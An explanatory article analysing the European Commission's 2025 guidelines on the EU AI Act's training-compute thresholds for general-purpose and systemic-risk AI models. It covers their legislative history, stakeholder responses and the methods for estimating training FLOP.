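# European Commission guidelines on general-purpose and systemic-risk AI models: the training-compute thresholds

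## The AI Act's two levels of duty for AI models

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications, and vary with the product's purpose. Chapter V covers the models inside these products, and its rules apply however the model is later used. A company that trains a large language model cannot know whether its customers will build a tutoring service or a legal research tool with it, so the Act places some duties on the company itself.

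The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must document its model and disclose certain facts about its training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them for dangers and reduce any they find. The level depends largely on the amount of computation used in training. A language model normally enters the lower level above 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and the upper level above 10^25. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it applies both thresholds in guidelines of 18 July 2025.

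### What each level requires

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different products. Article 53 sets four duties for its provider. The provider must write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify these duties on the grounds that downstream companies cannot meet their own obligations without knowing what the model can do, and that training data often includes protected works. Providers of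 open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they meet certain conditions.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of systemic-risk models, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists examples of such risks: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

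An engineer and a lawyer can probably produce most of what Article 53 requires, but complying with Article 55 takes people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Under the guidelines, that work should continue throughout the model's life, from the start of the main training run until after release.

### Computation as a measure of capability

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a model means repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numeric values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. Deutsch (2023), in *Here’s how the EU will regulate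 AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, reported the EU threshold in operations per second, which would have made it a rule about the size of data centres.

Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip for AI training that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 1,000 such chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in under four days and 10^25 in about a year. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

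If chip costs grow in proportion to compute, they also differ by a factor of 100 between the two thresholds. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that argued for stricter rules, used that assumption to estimate what developers spend on chips at 10^24 FLOP and above. Extending its estimates down on the same assumption gives a figure for 10^23 FLOP.

| Training compute | Time on 1,000 A100 chips at full speed | Cost of chips, from The Future Society's figures |
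|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 days | €1.3 million (extrapolated) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 weeks | €13 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 year | €135 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 years | €1.4 billion |

The Commission's estimate is lower: in its questions and answers, it puts the cost of training at 10^25 FLOP at "tens of millions of Euros", which implies hundreds of thousands at 10^23. Much of the gap probably arises because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. On either estimate, a modest start-up could pay for a run at the lower threshold, but a run at the upper one requires a large company or very large backers. Both estimates are old, and computation has become cheaper since.

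Lawmakers wanted a sign of how capable a model is, preferably one available before release. Researchers had found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused. More people also come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage.

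Each link in that chain is a correlation, and the last one, from capability to harm, is the weakest. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but they defend it as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination, because the alternatives are worse for that purpose. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet whose capabilities could be evaluated. A cloud company can check the figure from outside, and a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

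Critics doubt that the proxy will last. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the political deal on the Act, points to small models that outperformed larger ones after training on more and better data, and concludes that any FLOP threshold will decay over time. This objection is only partly right. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a small model trained on far more text may use as much compute as a large one. The objection does hold for better data and better algorithms, which produce more capability per operation.

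In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to defining systemic risk only by the advanced capabilities of single models, an objection that no change to the compute threshold would resolve. They argue that a modest model embedded deep in critical infrastructure can spread harm widely, while a model trained with enormous compute may do little damage if few institutions depend on it. Research on systemic risk in finance and other fields, they say, looks mainly at how the parts of a system interact.

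### One number in the law, one in the guidelines

Only the higher threshold is in the Act itself. Article 51(1) classifies a model as systemic-risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

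The Act sets no FLOP threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The 10^23 FLOP test is the Commission's own reading of Article 3(63). The guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", meaning that it indicates how the Commission will probably classify a model. EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) nevertheless presents 10^23 FLOP as the definition. The Commission can revise or withdraw its guidelines on its own, but changing the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk requires a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

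The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission, which wrote them, has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V through its AI Office, so no national regulator can take a milder or harsher view of who is covered. In its April 2025 consultation paper (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office announced that the guidelines would show how the Commission interprets the obligations when it enforces them, and the Commission commits in the final text to basing its enforcement on that interpretation.

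A provider that reads Article 3(63) more narrowly than the Commission may be right, but to establish this it would have to resist an enforcement decision and go to court. Few small companies will do that, so for them the guidelines probably work much like a rule. A large company with a valuable model at stake has more reason to challenge them.

### How 10^25 entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Parliament's position of June 2023 went further and would have required every provider of a "foundation model", the term then in use, to manage risks, involve independent experts in testing and run a quality management system.

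Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported, days before the final negotiations in December 2023, that France, Germany and Italy did not support the approach of Spain, which then chaired the Council. Deutsch reported that France and Germany worried that heavy rules would kill off European developers such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

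The negotiators kept light duties for everyone and reserved heavy ones for a few. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) describes a version that used two numerical tests to pick those few, training compute and the number of business users. By 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), compute alone triggered automatic classification, and the number of business users had become one of several criteria for individual decisions. Wide use would therefore not subject a model to the heavy duties without a decision by the Commission.

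The level of the compute threshold was undecided until late in the negotiations. The Future Society found that proposals that month ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. A July 2023 paper on frontier models had given 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off, and in October a United States executive order used the same figure as the threshold for a duty to report to the government. The deal of 8 December set the European threshold at 10^25, ten times lower. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea to the July paper but finds it unclear how the lower European figure relates to the danger discussed in that paper.

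The threshold's purpose is better documented than how the number was calculated. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to "capture the most advanced models". In December 2023, it covered OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and very little else. Deutsch cited experts who thought GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. The Future Society counted two developers, OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, named GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two more, but he relied on The Future Society's memo, so the two counts are not independent.

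A threshold of 10^24 would have covered more models. The Future Society counted ten above it, from six companies: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hacker supported this lower threshold, arguing that GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard already posed systemic risks and that compliance would add only about 1% to development costs.

That percentage also comes from The Future Society, which estimated that compliance would cost roughly €820,000 for a model that takes €61 million to build. The memo's estimate is on the high side because it was based on Parliament's stricter draft. However, the €61 million includes €41 million for staff, based on OpenAI's payroll. The percentage would be higher for a company that spends less on staff, but even as a share of hardware and energy costs alone, compliance comes to about 4%. Hacker's claim that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford compliance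 looks reasonable on these numbers.

The negotiators still chose the narrower threshold of 10^25. None of the six companies above 10^24 had its headquarters in the EU, so this choice spared no European developer at the time, but it gave Mistral and Aleph Alpha room to grow before the heavier duties would apply to them.

### When the duties took effect

Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, fifteen days after the Commission published the guidelines. From that day providers had to comply and the Commission could classify models as systemic-risk, but it could not yet impose penalties. Its enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, carry out its own evaluations of a model, and request measures up to and including the model's recall from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million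 for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the main dates for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, still shows August 2025 for the duties and August 2026 for enforcement.

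## The 10^23 FLOP test for a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) does not specify how much generality is "significant", but every company that trains a model needs to know this to tell whether Article 53 applies. The AI Office proposed a training-compute threshold and invited comments on it from 22 April to 22 May 2025.

In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the European Commission proposed that the AI Office presume a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training compute exceeded 10^22 FLOP, and presume the opposite below that figure. Evidence of the model's actual capabilities could rebut either presumption. In the guidelines of 18 July, the Commission replaced the presumption with an indicative criterion. A model now probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can either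 generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

| | Consultation paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP | Much narrower |
| Legal form | Rebuttable presumption | Indicative criterion | Little change |
| Speech | Only with evidence of generality | Part of the test | Wider |
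| Video made from text | Not mentioned | Part of the test | Wider |
| Images | Any generated image | Images made from text | Slightly narrower |
| Code-only models | Probably out of scope | Code counts as text | Probably wider |

The tenfold increase matters more than everything else in the table. On the cost estimates derived earlier from The Future Society's memo, a run at 10^22 FLOP takes chips worth about €130,000, and a thousand A100 chips at full speed would finish it in nine hours. The draft would therefore have covered companies with quite small budgets, and the final text leaves out most of those whose models fall between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

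The change of legal form probably makes less difference than it seems to. A presumption shifts the burden of proof to whoever disputes it. The Act creates one at 10^25 FLOP but none for classifying a model as general-purpose, and non-binding guidelines probably could not have added one. With an indicative criterion, the Commission would presumably have to show in court that a disputed model meets Article 3(63). Few disputes will reach court, however, and a provider above the figure still needs a good reason to treat its model as exempt. The Commission's publications differ in how firmly they state the test. Its *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule", while *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice that announced the guidelines, gives the two conditions without mentioning exceptions.

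### From a billion parameters to a number of operations

Both figures are based on recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act. It says that a model with "at least a billion of parameters" that has learned from "a large amount of data" by self-supervision, meaning without human labels, should count as general-purpose. The recital doesn't specify how much data is "a large amount".

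The AI Office chose training compute, a single figure that reflects both model size and data, rather than setting a separate minimum for data. It then estimated the compute used to train widely used models with about a billion parameters, based on either each model's size and data or the hours its developer had run the chips. The consultation paper contains four estimates and the guidelines contain eight. The Commission doesn't name the models, but its descriptions are detailed enough to match the models across the two lists. Training data for language models is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

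| Reference model | Training tokens | Draft estimate (FLOP) | Final estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | Not given | 3 × 10^21 | Dropped |
| Language, 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | Dropped |
| Language, 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Image generator, 1 billion | Not applicable | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Language, 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | – | 1.3 × 10^23 |
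| Language, 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | – | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | – | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Language, 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | – | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | – | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Language, 1 billion | Not given | – | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| **Geometric mean** | | **2.7 × 10^22** | **1.8 × 10^23** |

The geometric mean, an average suited to figures that differ by large factors, gives a fair idea of the centre of each list, though neither document includes it. The Commission writes only that the estimates "informed" its threshold, but in both versions the threshold is the power of ten just below this mean.

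The smallest model in the final list has 600 million parameters, below the recital's one billion, but passes 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, falls below the threshold. A literal reading of recital 98 would give the opposite result in both cases, provided that 3.3 trillion tokens still counts as "a large amount of data".

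### Whether the academic models should have stayed

A footnote to the guidelines explains the tenfold increase. According to the European Commission, academic groups or research non-profits had trained several models in the earlier list for research only, using less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission therefore considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It removed two of the draft's four models but kept a third, with 3.8 billion parameters, that was also below 10^23 FLOP.

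Leaving out the two university projects is defensible. Chapter V applies to models on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release. If the aim is to estimate how much compute companies in scope typically use to train a small model, university projects are not a suitable sample.

Recital 98, however, is about what a model can do, which does not depend on who trained it. A company that trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the same 3 trillion tokens would get much the same model as the academics did. That dataset was not unusually small either, since the 3.8-billion-parameter model that stayed in the list was trained on only a tenth more data. If its 3.3 trillion tokens count as a large amount, a model with exactly one billion parameters needs only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to satisfy the recital, which is much closer to the figure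 in the draft than to the final one.

The final figure does not depend on excluding the two academic models. If they are included with the other eight, the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which rounds to 10^23. Removing them from the draft's list without adding the six new models gives almost the same result. Either change would have been enough to move the threshold, but the footnote mentions only the exclusion, which is the more questionable of the two. The six new models are better evidence because they show companies training small models on 10 trillion tokens or more.

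Two further checks support the 10^23 FLOP figure. Most of the reference models have more than a billion parameters, which raises the mean, but scaling each estimate to exactly one billion parameters still gives a mean of 1.1 × 10^23. The highest estimate, 6.5 × 10^23, looks too high. It is based on chip hours and an assumption that the chips ran at half their peak speed. To use that much compute, a model of that size would have had to train on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the list. Without that estimate, the mean is 1.5 × 10^23.

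The threshold depends on which models the Commission chose, and recalculation cannot remove that weakness. The Commission calls the models "widely used" but gives no rule for selecting them, so a different list could have produced a different number. The list also reflects how developers trained models at one moment. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical "as of the time of writing", and developers have been training small models on ever more data. If the Commission repeats the exercise in a few years, it will probably find a higher typical figure, and raising the threshold to match would exempt models at least as capable as those it covers today. If it keeps the current threshold, more and more developers will reach it as computation gets cheaper.

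CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects that classifying models by compute departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on the technique a company uses. The objection has some force here, because the definition in Article 3(63) is neutral, referring to what a model can do. The Commission answers that nobody could write a complete list of the tasks a model must perform, and that the many companies affected need something they can check easily.

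### Which outputs count

The test has a second condition, on the model's modality (the type of content it produces), because compute alone would have included large but very specialised models. The Commission considers language the output that brings the widest range of abilities, since a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower, but includes those that work from text because users can ask them for almost any picture.

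Under the draft, a model trained only on speech was not presumed to be general-purpose. The AI Office gave the example of a speech model that matched text models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and concluded that it should still count as general-purpose. The final criterion includes such a model without a separate argument, because spoken language counts as language. This formally widens the class, though the draft would have included the best speech models based on their benchmark performance.

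The change to the treatment of code is less obvious, but it is the most likely of all the changes to bring in a company that expected to be out of scope. The AI Office had given the example of a model trained only on code, with 10^23 FLOP. It treated code as text, so the presumption applied, but it listed the model as out of scope because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines confirm in a footnote that text includes code, but they omit the example. A provider can still argue that its coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but it can no longer cite the Commission in support. The argument has also become harder to make now that people use coding models to analyse data, operate other software and carry out long tasks autonomously.

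The modality condition excludes much scientific AI, including models of weather or of proteins, such as ESM3, unless they are general in some other way. That seems plainly right for weather, but the treatment of music is harder to defend. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical case of general-purpose AI and mentions audio alongside text, images and video. A music generator that works from a text prompt can produce songs as varied as an image generator's pictures, yet the Commission describes making music as a narrow set of tasks and making images as a wide one. As a result, a company that sells an image generator must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, while a company whose model only generates music probably doesn't have to.

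### Exceptions in both directions

The Commission allows exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that produces the specified types of output is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks. The guidelines illustrate the rule with ten cases.

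| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | General-purpose |
| Trained on text, unable to do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | Not general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates text | Not general-purpose |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates speech | Not general-purpose |
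| Sharpens images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | Not general-purpose |
| Repairs damaged images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | Not general-purpose |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong output | Not general-purpose |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong output | Not general-purpose |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, sung lyrics are speech | Not general-purpose |
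| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates speech | Not general-purpose |

The transcription model produces text, and its developer used ten times the threshold compute, so the criterion indicates that it is general-purpose. The provider then has to consider what the model can competently do. If it can only turn speech into text, it is not a general-purpose model under Article 3(63), despite the indication. The chess model is not general-purpose either, because the criterion does not apply to a model that generates no language, images or video, and its narrow ability supports the same conclusion.

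The Commission makes each of these outcomes conditional, writing that the model is not general-purpose "if" it can only perform a narrow set of tasks. A transcription model that could also summarise, translate and answer questions about a meeting would have a much weaker claim to the exception, even if its provider sold it only for transcription.

Two of the examples do not fit the criterion they are supposed to illustrate. A model that sharpens or repairs images takes an image as input, not text, so it should fail the modality condition as worded. The Commission treats it as passing, probably because the reasoning is left over from the draft, where generating any image was enough. Both models fall outside the class of general-purpose models either way, but a provider of a model that edits images in many ways cannot tell from the guidelines whether the criterion applies to that model.

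In nine of the ten cases the model is not classed as general-purpose, and none of the cases shows a model below the threshold that is. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could produce such a model, because it can yield far more ability per operation than the small model's own training would suggest. The Commission could classify such a model as general-purpose at 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but the guidelines give a small company little warning of this. In practice, the exceptions are therefore likely to exempt more providers than they add.

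A provider also has to decide for itself whether an exception applies. The Act lets the provider of a systemic-risk model formally contest its classification, but the Commission's explanation of the general-purpose test contains no equivalent procedure. A company that decides its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose does not comply with Article 53, and finds out whether the Commission agrees only if the Commission looks into it.

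### What respondents asked for

The Commission asked stakeholders whether training compute was "currently the best metric" for generality and capability "despite its various shortcomings", and whether 10^22 FLOP was a reasonable threshold. It received contributions from hundreds of them. Several respondents published their answers, in which they mostly criticized the choice of compute and said little about where the threshold should be set.

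The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other firms in wholesale finance, answered no to the first question and yes to the second. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025) calls 10^22 FLOP sufficient for now, but says the test should also take account of the range of tasks a model can perform and the number of input types it accepts. It adds that many developers do not disclose their training compute, so customers such as banks cannot work out which class a model belongs to. The Commission made more use of modality in the final text, but it considers a model's outputs rather than its inputs.

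AFME also asked that well-defined, regulated uses such as credit assessment not count as general-purpose merely because of compute. This request was partly met. A model that can only score loan applications is outside the class, but a broad language model stays in it even if a bank uses it only for credit scoring, because Article 3(63) classifies models by what they can do.

BSA (2025), the trade association of enterprise software companies, called the threshold "arbitrary" and asked for a qualitative test based on a model's core capabilities. It argued that a figure in need of constant revision would make it hard for smaller companies to plan their investments. The Commission kept a numerical threshold but raised it tenfold within three months. The increase favoured companies, but such a large change lends some support to BSA's point about stability.

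*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute for now as better than the alternatives. It argues that the volume of data doesn't indicate its quality, and that the amount invested is even further removed from capability. It proposes capability tests as an optional second route because it considers benchmarks still too unstable to rely on alone. The final guidelines have no such route, but a provider could presumably use benchmark results to show that an exception applies. The Commission writes that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

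The most thorough criticism is in the *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) by FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit institute for scientific information. The institute argues that developers will optimise their models to stay under any compute limit, and that distillation already lets them do so without much loss of ability. It argues that benchmarks create the opposite incentive because developers advertise their scores, so a company that held its score down to avoid regulation would make its product look worse than its competitors'. Benchmarks are also cheap to run compared with training a model.

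This is a good argument, and the AI Office does not really answer it by saying in the consultation paper that benchmarks are "still too immature". Heim and Koessler have a better reply, which is that a developer needs to know before it collects its training data whether it must have a copyright policy. FIZ Karlsruhe also concedes that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so regulators would have to keep replacing the tests and resetting the pass mark.

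One of the institute's examples weakens its argument. The institute cites a report that OpenAI's o4-mini has about 8 billion parameters, and calculates that such a model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to exceed 10^22 FLOP, suggesting that a capable model might well fall short. The usual approximation gives a number closer to 200 billion, and both figures are far below 3 trillion, the smallest token count in the Commission's two lists. Even at the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a model of that size would need only about 2 trillion tokens.

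As a fallback, FIZ Karlsruhe suggested two thresholds. Models below the lower one would be outside the class, models above the higher one would be inside it, and those in between would be assessed on several factors. The Commission kept a single threshold with exceptions on both sides. This is simpler for most providers, but it gives those with unusual models no figure below which they can be sure their models are outside the class. The search for a better measure than compute continues. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an external study on how to categorise models.

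Open-source advocates raised another concern in a letter to the Commission, which the Open Source Initiative (2025) published in May. They complained that a handful of very large companies call their models open source while restricting how others may use them. Their example was Meta, whose licence forbids using its Llama models to train other AI systems. This concern affects who can claim the open-source exemption from parts of Article 53, not which models count as general-purpose. The Commission did tie the exemption to licences that allow free access, use, modification and distribution.

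None of these respondents asked for the largest change between the two texts, the increase from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. AFME was content with 10^22, and the others objected to relying on compute at all or wanted an alternative alongside it. Pressure for a higher figure may have come from other respondents, member states or the experts who advised the AI Office, but the only reason the Commission has given is the one in its footnote about academic models.

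## How training compute is counted

Developers have to estimate a model's training compute to compare it with the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, because nobody can measure the exact number of operations in a training run. In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission explains two ways to make the estimate and lists what developers should include.

### Two methods of estimation

The hardware-based method uses records of the chips:

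C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak speed that the chips reached. A developer with several types of chip uses a weighted average for H. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

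The architecture-based method multiplies the number of times data passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this comes to roughly:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, needs about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it uses about two operations per parameter per token.

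For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware method can check this. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would take about 26 days to reach the same total.

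In practice, the two methods give somewhat different estimates. In the European Commission's consultation paper, the AI Office applied both to one small model and got 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 23 models in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

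Utilisation is the main weakness of the hardware method. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, so a developer that guesses the figure could be wrong by a factor of three.

The architecture formula undercounts compute for long texts because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the text's length. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation raised the model's total by only 6%, from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

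The Commission tries to limit the formula to cases where this omission is harmless, but it seems to have misread its source. A footnote restricts the formula to models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, a condition that every modern language model easily meets. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the Commission cites, applies the condition instead to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. A dense model with 100 billion parameters has a width of around 10,000. Training such a model on texts of 120,000 tokens would take roughly twice as much compute as the formula gives.

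### Mixture-of-experts models and numerical precision

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token. The consultation paper defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass, which handled these models correctly. In the final text, P is the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" language models. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to count the operations in each pass, which again means counting only active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

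Whether a developer counts active or total parameters can decide a model's class. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger of two Thomson Reuters models as built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. If a developer trained a model of that design on 15 trillion tokens, counting active parameters would give 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the upper threshold, while counting all of them would give 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. Counting active parameters is right, because operations with the inactive ones never take place, but it leaves some very large models outside the systemic-risk class. The draft's wording was clearer, and the Commission should have kept it.

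The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the time. This seems fair, since Erben and colleagues report only marginal differences in capability between models trained at different precisions with the same number of operations. The rule does not settle how to count whole-number operations, which are not floating-point. Heim and Koessler had suggested that the Act refer simply to "operations".

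### A narrow count and a cumulative count

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For a model below the systemic-risk class, it means only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the developer must use cumulative training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

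The cumulative count follows recital 111 of the Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had already concluded from the recital that fine-tuning probably counts. The 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, did not settle whether fine-tuning counts.

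| Computation | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Applies to all models |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | No | Yes | Brings in models that learn from much machine-written text |
| Public synthetic data | No | No | Leaves out models that rely on open datasets |
| Earlier training of merged or reused weights | Unclear | Yes | Brings in models assembled from others |
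| Evaluations and safety testing | No | No | Little |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | No | Leaves out models with a modest final run after much research |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No | Leaves out small models that imitate large ones |
| Training reward models | No | No | Little so far |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No | Leaves out some models just below the threshold |

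The narrow count spares small developers some work and keeps some of their models below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all generated privately by a 10-billion-parameter model. The training takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes another 2 × 10^23. The narrow count excludes the text generation, so the smaller model stays below the threshold, although its cumulative figure would be 2.6 × 10^23.

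### The disputed items

Synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates for use in training, drew the most objections. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the industry paper in the German lobby register, asked the Commission to drop it from the count, arguing that only part of a generated dataset usually ends up in training and that isolating the compute for that part is "technically infeasible". Erben and colleagues also recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data. They consider generating it closer to collecting data than to training, because a developer can store it, sell it or use it for several models.

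The recital mentions synthetic data generation, however, so the Commission could hardly have excluded it entirely. It decided to count only the compute used to generate private synthetic data, explaining that developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic data from other public material. Developers must also count the compute for output they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. This answers part of the industry objection, since developers no longer have to trace which samples they kept.

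The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to count when a developer buys the data from another company, because the buyer may not know which model produced it or how much the seller discarded. The AI Office had proposed allowing reasonable estimates in such cases. The final annex omits that passage, but its general tolerance for error probably serves the same purpose.

The rule on merged weights is stricter than the one Erben and colleagues proposed for mixture-of-experts models built from existing ones. If a developer combines four models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total under the Commission's rule is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic-risk models. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the four, because the combined model's capabilities don't increase in proportion to the total compute. They concede that developers could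 use this method to hide compute, which is a good reason to prefer the Commission's rule. The Commission doesn't say how to count compute when the combined models share an ancestor, but it would make sense to count the ancestor's training once.

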